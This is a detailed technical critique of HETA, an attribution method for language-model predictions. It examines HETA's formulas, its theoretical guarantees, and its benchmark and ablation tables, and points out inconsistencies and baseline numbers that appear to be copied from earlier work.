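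$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\ell,h} \Phi^{(\ell,h)}(i \to T)\,\bigl\|v_i^{(\ell,h)} W_O^{(\ell,h)}\bigr\|_1 .$$

The sum runs over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$. The rollout $\Phi$ follows only paths ending at the target's position. The second factor is the length of the projected value vector, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. $Z$ is the total over all tokens, so the weights sum to one.

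The formula does not define $\Phi$ for a single head, since standard rollout averages over the heads and multiplies all the layers. A natural reading is that $\Phi^{(\ell,h)}$ is the share that leaves position $i$ through head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and reaches the target's position through the layers above. $M$ would then score positions rather than tokens. For example, if a full stop has collected information about its sentence by layer 20, what it passes on from there would count towards the full stop rather than the words that supplied the information.

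### Curvature

Let $g$ be the log-probability of the target. The gradient of $g$ contains its slope with respect to each number in the embeddings, and the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. Pramanik and colleagues use the Hessian because the gradient can be zero even where a larger change in the input would change $g$.

Their example is a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise:

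$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

At $(0, 0)$ both the output and the gradient are zero, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients can fail in the same way. If its baseline is $(-1, -1)$, the unit stays inactive along the path to $(0, 0)$, so both inputs score zero.

The example is a good reason to test finite changes, as masking does, but not to use the Hessian, because the function is flat around $(0, 0)$ and its second derivatives there are also zero. The smooth version $\log(1 + e^z)$ has nearly the same problem. At $z = -5$, the slope is 0.0067 and the second derivative is 0.0066. Raising $z$ by 7 increases the output by 2.12, but using the slope alone gives an estimate of 0.05, and adding curvature raises it only to 0.21. The log-probability of a choice between two words is a mirror image of this function, so both signals almost vanish when the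 model is very confident. Curvature does help at a maximum or minimum. For example, $x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$ but a second derivative of 2.

Computing the whole Hessian is impractical. GPT-J-6B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 512 tokens has about 2.1 million of them, and $H$ has more than four trillion entries. A program can still compute the product of $H$ with a chosen vector $r$ by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with $r$ and differentiating again. HETA averages over $m$ such products:

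$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl\|\Pi_i H\,\Pi_i r_k\bigr\|_1 .$$

Each entry of $r_k$ is randomly 1 or −1, and $\Pi_i$ keeps only the entries that belong to token $i$.

Because $\Pi_i$ appears on both sides of $H$, this estimate ignores interactions between tokens. Suppose each of two tokens has a single number as its embedding and $g = x_1 x_2$. The effect of each token depends entirely on the other, yet $S$ is zero for both. In their theoretical appendix, Pramanik and colleagues define $S$ over every entry in a token's rows of $H$, which would give each token a value of 1. The printed algorithm uses the narrower definition, so it omits the interactions they cite as a reason for using second derivatives.

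There is independent evidence that curvature can improve an attribution, but for a different quantity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the common practice of using gradients to estimate what happens when one internal vector replaces another. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two vectors, their corrected estimate is

$$\nabla g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta .$$

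A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network. The curvature of the changed neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the network's curvature (0.04), and a correction based only on the neuron's curvature was worse than no correction.

HETA's $S$ uses the whole network, but it ignores the gradient, the sign of the curvature and the direction of the change. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, and $g$ has a second derivative of 10 along the first but doesn't curve along the second. If masking changes only the second number, the correction is zero, but $S$ is 10. Zhang and Wang's results therefore support measuring curvature along the actual change, but are little evidence for or against averaging it over random directions.

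### The effect of masking

The other signal is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token:

$$I_i = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{p_v^{(i)}},$$

where $p_v$ is the original probability of word $v$ and $p_v^{(i)}$ its probability when token $i$ is masked. In the sailing example, masking "boat" lowers the probability of "sail" from 0.60 to 0.15. If "flag" is the only alternative, the divergence is $0.6\log(0.60/0.15) + 0.4\log(0.40/0.85)$, or about 0.53.

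Unlike the leave-one-out effect, the divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the target from one that opposes it. It also includes changes in the probabilities of other words. If masking leaves the target's probability at 0.6 but swaps the probabilities of two alternatives, 0.3 and 0.1, the leave-one-out effect is zero and the divergence is about 0.22.

$I$ is therefore the same whether the target word is "sail" or "flag". $M$ is also the same for both, because the attention weights and value vectors depend only on the prompt. Of HETA's three parts, only $S$ depends on the target word.

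The two signals also have different units. If a model stored its embeddings at half their size and doubled them in its first step, its predictions and $I$ would stay the same, but $S$ would be four times as large. Setting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5 therefore doesn't give the signals equal influence. Pramanik and colleagues tried five mixtures with $\beta + \gamma = 1$, and equal values gave the lowest faithfulness error, 0.108, compared with 0.179 for masking alone and 0.254 for curvature alone. The best mixture could differ for a model with larger or smaller embeddings.

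### How multiplication changes the ranking

Suppose a prompt contains a rare name, a noun that supplies the evidence and a comma. The combined signal in this invented example is $\beta S + \gamma I$:

| Token | Combined signal | Transition weight | Product | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| noun | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| comma | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

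With uniform weighting, the name would rank first, with a normalised score of 0.53 against 0.35 for the noun. The transition weights reverse that order, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the noun becomes pivotal and the name ancillary. The noun ranks above the name whenever its weight is more than $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ times the name's.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the name had a high signal. Masking a rare name might disturb the model simply because the text becomes unusual, in which case a low transition weight corrects the score. But if the answer does depend on the name, and $M$ is low because rollout underestimates the route the information takes, HETA understates a dependence that masking had measured correctly.

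Multiplication also loses one advantage of transition weights. When a prompt states a fact twice, $M$ might show which copy the model used, but $I$ may be zero for both copies, which makes the product zero however large the weight is. Only the curvature term could then give any credit to the copy the model used.

### The theoretical guarantees

Pramanik and colleagues present HETA as the best way to combine its parts. They prove that choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to fit the measured drops in log-probability gives a better fit than any other score of the same form. This follows from the definition of a best fit, and the proof does not cover scores of another form, such as one without $M$. The experiments also use fixed values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ instead of fitted ones.

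They also argue that the scores should roughly add up to the total drop from masking all the tokens. But the weights in $M$ sum to one, so the sum becomes an average. If three tokens each account for a drop of 1 and have equal weights, then with $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ the scores add up to 1, although the total drop is 3.

The main theorem for HETA gives an upper limit on its error that is supposed to be lower than the limits for gradients or masking alone. The proof takes the lower of those two limits and subtracts amounts proportional to $\beta$ and $\gamma$. As printed, the limit becomes negative if either constant is large enough, but the error is an absolute value and can't be below zero. Adding a positive number to a score also doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the truth, so the support for HETA has to come from the experiments.

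### Whether the weight is a causal gate

Pramanik and colleagues call $M$ a causal gate and prove that a token with $M_i = 0$ gets a score of zero. This follows directly from the multiplication, but it hardly ever applies, because softmax gives every visible token some positive attention. With attention scores of 10 and 0, the lower-scoring token still gets a weight of about 0.00005. Unless rounding removes the weight or a value vector has a length of exactly zero, $M$ is positive for every earlier token, so it scales these tokens without excluding any. It is only guaranteed to exclude tokens after the predicting position, which couldn't have affected the prediction anyway.

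"Causal" has two meanings here. A causal mask determines which positions can send information to which others, while a causal effect is the change in the output that results from changing something else. Paths that respect the mask show where information could have travelled, but not whether it affected the target.

Pramanik and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that the gate also reflects the residual connections and feed-forward blocks, because HETA combines rollout with the Hessian. This is true of the final score, since $S$ and $I$ come from the whole network, but not of $M$, which contains only attention and value vectors. They also report that removing the tokens the gate selects lowers the target's log-probability more than removing those chosen by any other method they compared. That would make $M$ useful for ranking tokens, but not a gate. Their ablations and patching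 test examine its usefulness for ranking more directly.

$M$ may also inherit rollout's drift towards the first token. In the earlier twelve-layer example, rollout gave the first of three tokens 97.6 percent of the weight. Even if that token's value vector were a tenth as long as the others, multiplying the weights by vector length would still leave it with about 80 percent of the total. How much this affects HETA depends on how $\Phi$ represents the residual connection.

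### The test set and its labels

To test alignment, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts, each with part of a story summary from NarrativeQA, a science passage from SciQ and the SciQ question about that passage. In one prompt, the story is about a woman returning to her village after a storm, the passage says that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where in the plant it takes place. The science passage always contains the answer word, and the story is irrelevant. The researchers use HETA to explain the first token of the model's answer.

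Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the tokens in the science passage that were necessary for the answer. Only tokens that both models marked count as evidence. The models' marks agreed with an F1 of 0.91. Two human experts then labelled 200 of the prompts. Against these labels, the shared marks had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.88, so about 7 percent of the marked tokens were wrong and 12 percent of the tokens the experts considered necessary were missing.

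These are good labels for where the answer is stated, and errors of this size are unlikely to explain large differences between methods. They come from language models, although the paper sometimes calls them human annotations. The audit also doesn't show whether the model being explained used the passage or produced the answer from its training.

### Results on four models

The experiments covered four decoder-only models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three benchmarks that Zhao and Shan had used for *ReAGent*. LongRA tests whether a model connects two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", across an irrelevant sentence. TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio asks the model to continue a biography. Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine methods and considered *ReAGent* the strongest of them. The table gives Soft-NC, which measures how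 much the prediction changes when high-scoring tokens lose their content, and DSA, the score on marked evidence minus the score on the story. Each cell lists HETA first and *ReAGent* second, and higher is better:

| Model | LongRA, Soft-NC | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC | WikiBio, Soft-NC | Story and science, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1 / 1.66 | 9.0 / 1.47 | 3.90 / 1.25 | 4.65 / 3.50 |
| GPT-J-6B | 10.3 / 1.68 | 9.2 / 1.45 | 3.80 / 1.22 | 4.80 / 3.60 |
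| Phi-3-Medium (14B) | 10.8 / 1.66 | 9.5 / 1.47 | 4.20 / 1.25 | 4.25 / 3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.9 / 1.55 | 8.6 / 1.28 | 3.70 / 1.15 | 5.10 / 3.78 |

HETA also had the highest Soft-NS, the corresponding sufficiency score, in every case. It scored between 2.04 and 2.60, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for *ReAGent*.

The lead in Soft-NC is suspiciously large. If the values are natural logarithms of the ratio to random scores, as in *ReAGent*'s evaluation, 10.3 means that HETA's scores changed the prediction about 30,000 times as much as random ones. The distance between two predictions can't exceed 1, so the random scores would have changed the prediction by less than 0.00004. That seems too small an effect for damaging a random part of a 36-token prompt.

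Part of HETA's lead may come from the size of its scores, which Huang and Chan showed distorts the soft tests. HETA's raw scores have no upper limit, so they need rescaling before the test, and the choice of scale affects the result. Huang and Chan also proposed Grad-ELLM, which uses gradients to weight the components of the internal vectors and attention to weight the tokens. When all methods retained the same amount of input, Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

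A conventional deletion test on GPT-J and LongRA produced much smaller differences. HETA had an AOPC of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for *ReAGent* and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients. GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport that was not in the main comparison, had 0.59. The reported standard deviations are below 0.04, so HETA's 0.01 lead over GiLOT could be chance. This test suggests that HETA is at best slightly more faithful than the strongest alternatives.

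### Problems with the baseline results

Many of the baseline results for GPT-J match numbers that Zhao and Shan had published for other methods, averaged over six models. The table gives Soft-NC for LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, in that order:

| Method named in the HETA paper | GPT-J-6B | Method named in the *ReAGent* paper | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | Input × Gradient | 1.423, 1.463, 0.490 |
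| Integrated Gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | Integrated Gradients | 1.865, 1.536, 1.384 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | Gradient Shap | 1.101, 1.892, 0.108 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | LIME | 0.412, 0.249, 1.906 |
| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | Attention rollout | 0.209, 0.047, 0.211 |

The Soft-NS values in these rows match too, which makes 30 matches in all. For Llama-3.1-70B, the LongRA values for the same five methods match Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, a much smaller model. Chance is not a plausible explanation. Most likely, the numbers come from the earlier paper and ended up under the wrong names, so they don't show how these methods perform on GPT-J or Llama.

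The results for the other baselines are also doubtful. *ReAGent*, fAML and two further methods each have the same scores on Phi-3-Medium as on Qwen2.5-3B, across all three benchmarks and both metrics. Zhao and Shan had reported a Soft-NC of 5.48 for *ReAGent* on GPT-J and LongRA, more than three times the 1.68 in the HETA paper. HETA's 10.3 is higher than both figures, but the two papers may have used different random baselines. Pramanik and colleagues state that *ReAGent* is consistently second, but on GPT-J and LongRA it scored lower than Integrated Gradients (1.87) and PML (2.05), which compares the internal vectors of answer and context tokens.

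HETA's DSA values reach 5.10, above the limit of 1 explained earlier, and four other methods also exceed that limit. One of them, *ReAGent*, has DSA values between 3.35 and 3.78, even though it produces its scores with a softmax, which makes them non-negative and sum to one. The other three score above 2, while the remaining five methods score between −0.52 and −0.09, inside the permitted range. An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, contains the same values. HETA's DSA on Phi-3-Medium is 4.25 in the main results but 4.85 in the tests of running time, a much larger gap than the reported standard deviation of less than 0.05. Without knowing the actual scale, one can't tell how much more of its total score HETA places on the evidence.

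Two practical tests avoid these metrics. In one, the researchers masked the lowest-scoring 60 percent of the tokens before a model checked a claim against a text. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 3.7 points with HETA's scores and by 2.0 with *ReAGent*'s. In the other, they gave an external tool only the tokens that held the top 40 percent of the total score, and the gains were 4.1 points with HETA and 2.1 with *ReAGent*. HETA did better in both tests, but as with AT2's pruning test, better answers don't prove that the scores are faithful.

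In the decoding test, HETA's metrics changed by at most 0.9 percent across all four models, including Llama-3.1-70B, while those of the baselines changed by 2.1 to 5.2 percent. Pramanik and colleagues attribute this difference to HETA's design and suggest that other methods depend more directly on sampled outputs. Their suggestion can't explain why attention rollout changed by 2.1 to 4.0 percent, since it uses only attention weights and is an ingredient of $M$.

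### Running time

HETA needs at least one run of the model per masked token and several more for the curvature. Pramanik and colleagues put the overhead at about 1.4 times the running time of methods that use only gradients or masking. They also tested cheaper substitutes for the full Hessian. The times are for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J-6B on one A100 graphics card:

| Curvature term | Seconds | AOPC | F1 with marked evidence |
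|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 455 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Low-rank approximation | 330 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Six layers only | 305 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Squared gradients instead | 240 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The low-rank version keeps the 64 most important directions of curvature and loses little accuracy. Replacing curvature with squared gradients loses more accuracy, which is some evidence that second derivatives provide information that gradients don't.

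For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers computed curvature only in the last six of the model's 80 layers, so $S$ presumably refers to the vectors entering those layers, which already mix information from many tokens. The reported peak memory was 74.5 GB, but the model's parameters alone take up about 140 GB at the usual two bytes each, so they must have been compressed or stored partly outside the GPU.

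The times are also hard to reconcile with the stated text lengths. The paper reports the same 455, 330 and 305 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens as for texts of 512, although doubling the length doubles the number of tokens to mask and makes each run longer. Even the times for 512 tokens seem too short. GPT-J needs about 12 billion arithmetic operations per token, so masking each token in turn in 1,000 texts of that length takes roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. At the A100's maximum speed of about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this would take 10,000 seconds, or about half that if the software reuses its results for the tokens before each mask. Computing the curvature term would take additional time. The reported times would be plausible for much shorter prompts, such as the averages of 35 to 50 tokens that Zhao and Shan give for these benchmarks.

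## What happens when the transition weights are made uniform

The most direct test of HETA's transition weight $M$ is to remove it, or to give every token the same weight, and measure what gets worse. Pramanik and colleagues did both in an ablation, a comparison of the full method with versions that lack some of its parts. The full score is $M_i(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$, where $S_i$ measures curvature and $I_i$ the effect of masking the token. The ungated version drops $M$, and the uniform version replaces it with equal weights. Three more versions use a single component each:

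| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA | Noise sensitivity (lower is better) | Active/passive robustness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ungated | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 0.038 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| $M$ only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 | 0.031 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
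| Masking only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The Soft-NC, Soft-NS and DSA scores come from GPT-J-6B, with 1,000 random prompts per dataset. The two soft scores cover LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and DSA covers the prompts that combine a story with a science passage. For the other three columns, the paper's stated defaults are Phi-3-Medium and TellMeWhy. But F1 requires marked tokens, which only the story-and-science prompts have.

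Full HETA does best on every measure except noise sensitivity, where masking alone is slightly more stable. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that equal weights make pivotal and ancillary tokens harder to distinguish. They also suggest that $M$ alone overrates frequent words that have little effect, curvature alone overrates peripheral words, and masking alone overrates rare words. These suggestions are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how the scores relate to word frequency, which would be easy to measure.

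### Equal weights cannot change the ranking

The formula contradicts the conclusion about blurring. Let $c_i = \beta S_i + \gamma I_i$ be the ungated score. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, uniform weighting multiplies every score by $1/n$, so

$$\frac{c_i}{n} > \frac{c_j}{n} \iff c_i > c_j, \qquad \frac{c_i/n}{\sum_j c_j/n} = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Making the transition weights uniform doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, or their scores once they are scaled to sum to one. In the earlier example, a rare name, a noun and a comma had combined signals of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With uniform weights, these become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.07. The name still ranks first, and its normalised score is 0.53 in both cases.

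The ungated and uniform versions should therefore have the same active/passive robustness, which depends only on ranks. Their F1 should also match if it compares a fixed number of top tokens, and their DSA should match because it uses normalised scores. But the table shows differences of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.14.

Uniform weights could change only measures that depend on the scale of the scores, and scale doesn't explain the reported numbers either. In a 36-token prompt, uniform weights should reduce noise sensitivity from 0.049 to about 0.0014 if Pramanik and colleagues measured it on the raw scores, or leave it at 0.049 if they normalised the scores first. They report 0.038. F1 would depend on scale if they selected tokens with a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 in their figures. But dividing every score by 36 would leave hardly any token above that threshold, so F1 would be close to zero rather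 than the reported 0.74.

The effect on the soft scores depends on how the researchers converted HETA's unbounded scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. Dividing by the largest score or by the total cancels the factor $1/n$. Capping scores at 1 leaves the factor in place, so the smaller scores under uniform weights would lead to less damage to the input and a lower Soft-NC. The reported Soft-NC does fall, but only by 0.42, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5 if Soft-NC is a natural logarithm.

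For long texts, however, HETA normalises the weights separately in overlapping 512-token windows, so equal weights could be larger in a shorter last window than in the others. This shouldn't affect the ablation, because the standard text length in the experiments is 512 tokens, which fits in one window.

Random variation may be the simplest explanation. The curvature estimate and the soft tests both use random numbers, and each result is an average of three runs. Pramanik and colleagues give only upper limits for the standard deviations, 0.2 for the first three columns and 0.04 for the last three. The differences in Soft-NS, DSA and noise sensitivity are below these limits, and the other three differences are at most about twice the limits.

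If "uniform" does mean equal weights, the two rows are repeated measurements of the same method. The gap between them then shows how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the weights, and the benefit of $M$ should be clearly larger than that:

| Measure | Gap between ungated and uniform | Lead of full HETA over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | 0.42 | 5.47 |
| Soft-NS | 0.08 | 0.47 |
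| DSA | 0.14 | 3.02 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Active/passive robustness | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The leads in Soft-NC and DSA are far larger than the unexplained gap. The lead in F1 is only twice the gap, and the lead in noise sensitivity is about equal to it, so there is no good evidence that $M$ makes the scores less sensitive to noise.

### Uniform attention is not uniform weighting

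The researchers may instead have made the attention weights uniform inside the rollout and kept the lengths of the value vectors. $M$ would then still vary from token to token, so the ranking could change.

In a decoder, however, uniform attention leads to very unequal token weights. With three tokens, the first can attend only to itself, the second divides its attention between two positions and the third between three. If attention and the residual connection have equal shares, rollout gives the last position these weights:

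| Layers | First token | Second token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

After twelve layers, the first token has more than 100 times the weight of the last. HETA adds up contributions from all layers, which would reduce this imbalance but not remove it, because every later position still attends to the first token.

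This version would explain the direction of some differences. The story comes before the science passage, so favouring early tokens would move part of the score from the evidence to the story and lower DSA. Changing a sentence from active to passive moves its words, so weights that depend on position would also lower active/passive robustness. But weights this unequal should probably have changed DSA by more than 0.14.

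A milder variant would replace the rollout with a constant, so $M$ would depend only on the lengths of the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer vectors in BERT, so this variant might favour rare words.

Pramanik and colleagues describe the ablation as using "equal token weights" in place of $M$, which matches neither variant. They also call $M$ learned, although its formula has no trained parameters apart from the model's own. They state that their supplementary code includes scripts to reproduce every table, so the script for this ablation should show which calculation they used.

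### Other numbers that do not fit together

Full HETA's average Soft-NC for GPT-J over the three benchmarks is 7.77 in the main results but 9.78 in the ablation, though the two should be the same. The gap of 2.01 is about ten times the stated limit on the standard deviation, so a different random sample of prompts is an unlikely cause. Using the wrong model would not explain it either, because the other three models average between 7.40 and 8.17.

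Including the story-and-science prompts as a fourth dataset would produce 9.78 only if their Soft-NC were about 15.8. Leaving out WikiBio gives an average Soft-NC of 9.75, which is much closer, and an average Soft-NS of 2.18, which differs from the reported 2.31 by less than the stated limit. The ablation may therefore have covered only two of the three benchmarks. The comparison between versions would still be fair if they all used the same data, but it would omit the benchmark on which HETA's Soft-NC is lowest.

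Another discrepancy concerns the versions with a single signal. In the experiment mentioned earlier, with different mixtures of curvature and masking, Pramanik and colleagues used the full formula, with $M$ in place throughout:

| $\beta$ (curvature) | $\gamma$ (masking) | F1 | Active/passive robustness | Noise sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
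| 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.022 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.027 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.025 | 0.108 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.087 | 0.254 |

The top row is $M$ times masking and the bottom row is $M$ times curvature. On the three measures that both tables include, these rows are identical to "masking only" and "curvature only" in the component ablation, which supposedly leave $M$ out. If $M$ raises robustness from 0.68 to 0.91 when it multiplies both signals, it seems implausible that it has no effect on either signal alone.

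Most likely, both tables report the same results and one of the two descriptions is wrong. If the single-signal versions included $M$, the component ablation never tested curvature or masking without it. If the weighting experiment left $M$ out at both ends, its top and bottom rows differ from the middle rows in whether they include $M$, as well as in the balance between the signals. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, the earlier draft, has the same numbers in both tables, so the problem predates the final revision.

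Pramanik and colleagues write that removing the curvature term lowers Soft-NC from 9.78 to 3.12 or 2.23. But they describe the version that scores 3.12 as also lacking the masking signal, and the version that scores 2.23 as also lacking $M$, so neither number isolates the effect of curvature.

### A mixture that scores below both of its parts

The DSA values are the hardest to explain. The ungated score is a mixture of curvature and masking, yet its average DSA is 1.68, while curvature alone has 2.97 and masking alone 2.74. According to the definition in the paper's appendix, DSA is the normalised score of the marked evidence minus that of the story. For a single prompt, it follows that

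$$\text{DSA}_{\text{mix}} = w\,\text{DSA}_S + (1-w)\,\text{DSA}_I, \qquad w = \frac{\beta \sum_i S_i}{\beta \sum_i S_i + \gamma \sum_i I_i}.$$

The mixture's DSA must lie between the DSA of curvature alone and that of masking alone. If curvature has a DSA of 0.4, masking has 0.2 and curvature supplies a quarter of the total score, the mixture has a DSA of 0.25.

An average over many prompts can fall outside this range because $w$ varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose curvature has a DSA of 0.8 on one prompt and 0 on another, and masking has the opposite values. Both signals average 0.4. If the signal with a DSA of 0 supplies 90 percent of the total score each time, the mixture has a DSA of 0.08 on both prompts. The mixture's average can therefore fall below both signals' averages if the signals disagree strongly and the worse one usually supplies most of the total score.

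The published averages would require an extreme version of this. The average for the mixture can't be lower than the average of the worse signal on each prompt. If $D$ is the average absolute difference between the two signals' DSA values, then

$$1.68 \ge \frac{2.97 + 2.74 - D}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \ge 2.35.$$

The signals would have to differ by at least 2.35 on a typical prompt, although their averages differ by only 0.23. A difference of 2.35 would be enough only if the worse signal supplied nearly all of the score on every prompt. If it supplied three quarters of the score each time, the typical difference would have to be 4.7.

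The problem remains even if the single-signal versions include $M$. Full HETA, rather than the ungated mixture, would then be a mixture of those two versions, and its 4.70 is above both. By the same reasoning, the signals would have to differ by at least 3.69 on average, with the better one dominating nearly every time. Skipping the normalisation doesn't help either, because DSA would then be a weighted sum, and with both constants at 0.5 the mixture's DSA would be exactly 2.86.

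The definition of DSA in the paper's main text does allow another explanation. It counts only tokens that the attribution method itself selects as important, so the selection can change when the signals are mixed:

| Signal | Evidence token A | Evidence token B | Story token | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Equal mixture | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

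If only the top token counts, each separate signal has a DSA of 0.40, but the mixture has a DSA of −0.35 because the story token that ranked second under both signals ranks first in the mixture. Under the appendix's definition, all three have a DSA of 0.05. This effect could lower the average if it occurred on many prompts, but it can't explain the difference between the ungated and uniform versions, which select the same tokens. It also can't explain the DSA values above 1 discussed in the previous section.

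### Patching and practical tests

The patching test compares full HETA with the ungated version and doesn't use uniform weights. Pramanik and colleagues ranked the tokens of 2,000 prompts from the three benchmarks. They then took what each top-ranked token sends directly to the target's position and replaced it with the corresponding contribution from a reference run. A large drop in the target's log-probability means that the contribution mattered. Each cell gives GPT-J-6B first and Llama-3.1-70B second:

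| Method | Rank correlation with the effects of patching | Drop in log-probability, top five tokens | Share of the top ten with almost no effect (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.143 / 0.139 | 12% / 14% |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.105 / 0.101 | 21% / 23% |
| Ungated HETA | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.089 / 0.086 | 27% / 28% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.081 / 0.079 | 30% / 31% |
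| Gradients | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.067 / 0.064 | 35% / 36% |

$M$ makes a large difference on both models, but the absolute effects are small. A drop of 0.143 means patching the top five tokens makes the target about 13 percent less likely, compared with about 9 percent for the ungated version. The effects may be small partly because the patches leave indirect routes through other positions intact.

The test's design also favours $M$. A token's direct contribution to the target's position is an attention weight times a projected value vector, and $M$ combines the same two quantities. Curvature and masking measure a token's influence by every route, so the ungated version can rank a token highly for indirect influence that this test doesn't count. Attention rollout does poorly, so attention without value vectors is not enough to do well here. The comparison doesn't include $M$ alone. If $M$ alone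 also had a correlation of about 0.78, the other two signals would add nothing on this test.

The causal tracing baseline is also puzzling, because it ranks tokens by the effects of an intervention. If it used the same patches as the test, its ranking would match the measured effects perfectly, but the correlation is 0.62. It must therefore use a different intervention, which the paper doesn't describe.

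The practical tests remove one component at a time and average the results over four models. For the first column, the researchers copied value vectors in a middle layer from a prompt with the evidence into a similar prompt without it. They then checked whether at least one of the five highest-ranked tokens came from the evidence. For the second, they replaced the answer in the text with a plausible wrong one and measured AOPC. The last two columns give the gains, in percentage points, on the two practical tasks from the previous section:

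| Version | Evidence in the top five | AOPC with a replaced answer | Fact-checking | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | +3.7 | +4.1 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Without $M$ | 0.70 | 0.45 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| *ReAGent* | 0.68 | 0.44 | +2.0 | +2.1 |

Removing $M$ hurts HETA the most on all four measures. Without it, HETA is only slightly better than *ReAGent* on the first two and worse on the two practical tasks. The component ablation used different tasks. The results on the first two measures and on fact-checking do not depend on the questionable DSA scale.

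$M$ isn't the most important component on every measure, though. Removing the masking signal in the weighting experiment lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.68, while removing $M$ in the component ablation lowered it only to 0.79. This comparison assumes that the weighting experiment kept $M$ in place at both ends.

Full HETA's advantage over the ungated version holds despite the problems with the uniform row. It appears with different measures and models, and it is usually much larger than the unexplained gap between the ungated and uniform results. However, all the evidence comes from one research group, and some of it comes from tables that contradict each other. The experiments also don't show why $M$ helps. It may identify the tokens that the prediction depends on, but it may also concentrate the scores on fewer tokens or favour certain positions.

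### An ablation that would settle the question

A better ablation would compute $S_i$, $I_i$ and $M_i$ once for each prompt, store them and build every version from the same numbers. Any difference between versions would then come from the weights, as in the PR-XAI comparison, which changed only the edge weights. The following weights would separate the possible explanations:

| Weights | What they preserve | What they remove |
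|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Everything | Nothing |
| Equal weights | Nothing | All differences between tokens |
| $M$ shuffled within the prompt | The spread of the weights | The link between weight and token |
| Average $M$ at each position in other prompts | The effect of position | The effect of the prompt's words |
| Rollout without value lengths | The routes through the layers | The size of what passes along them |
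| Value lengths without rollout | The size of the value vectors | The routes through the layers |

Equal weights would provide a way to check the software. With the same random numbers, they must reproduce the ungated ranking and normalised scores to within rounding error. If they don't, the code contains a mistake.

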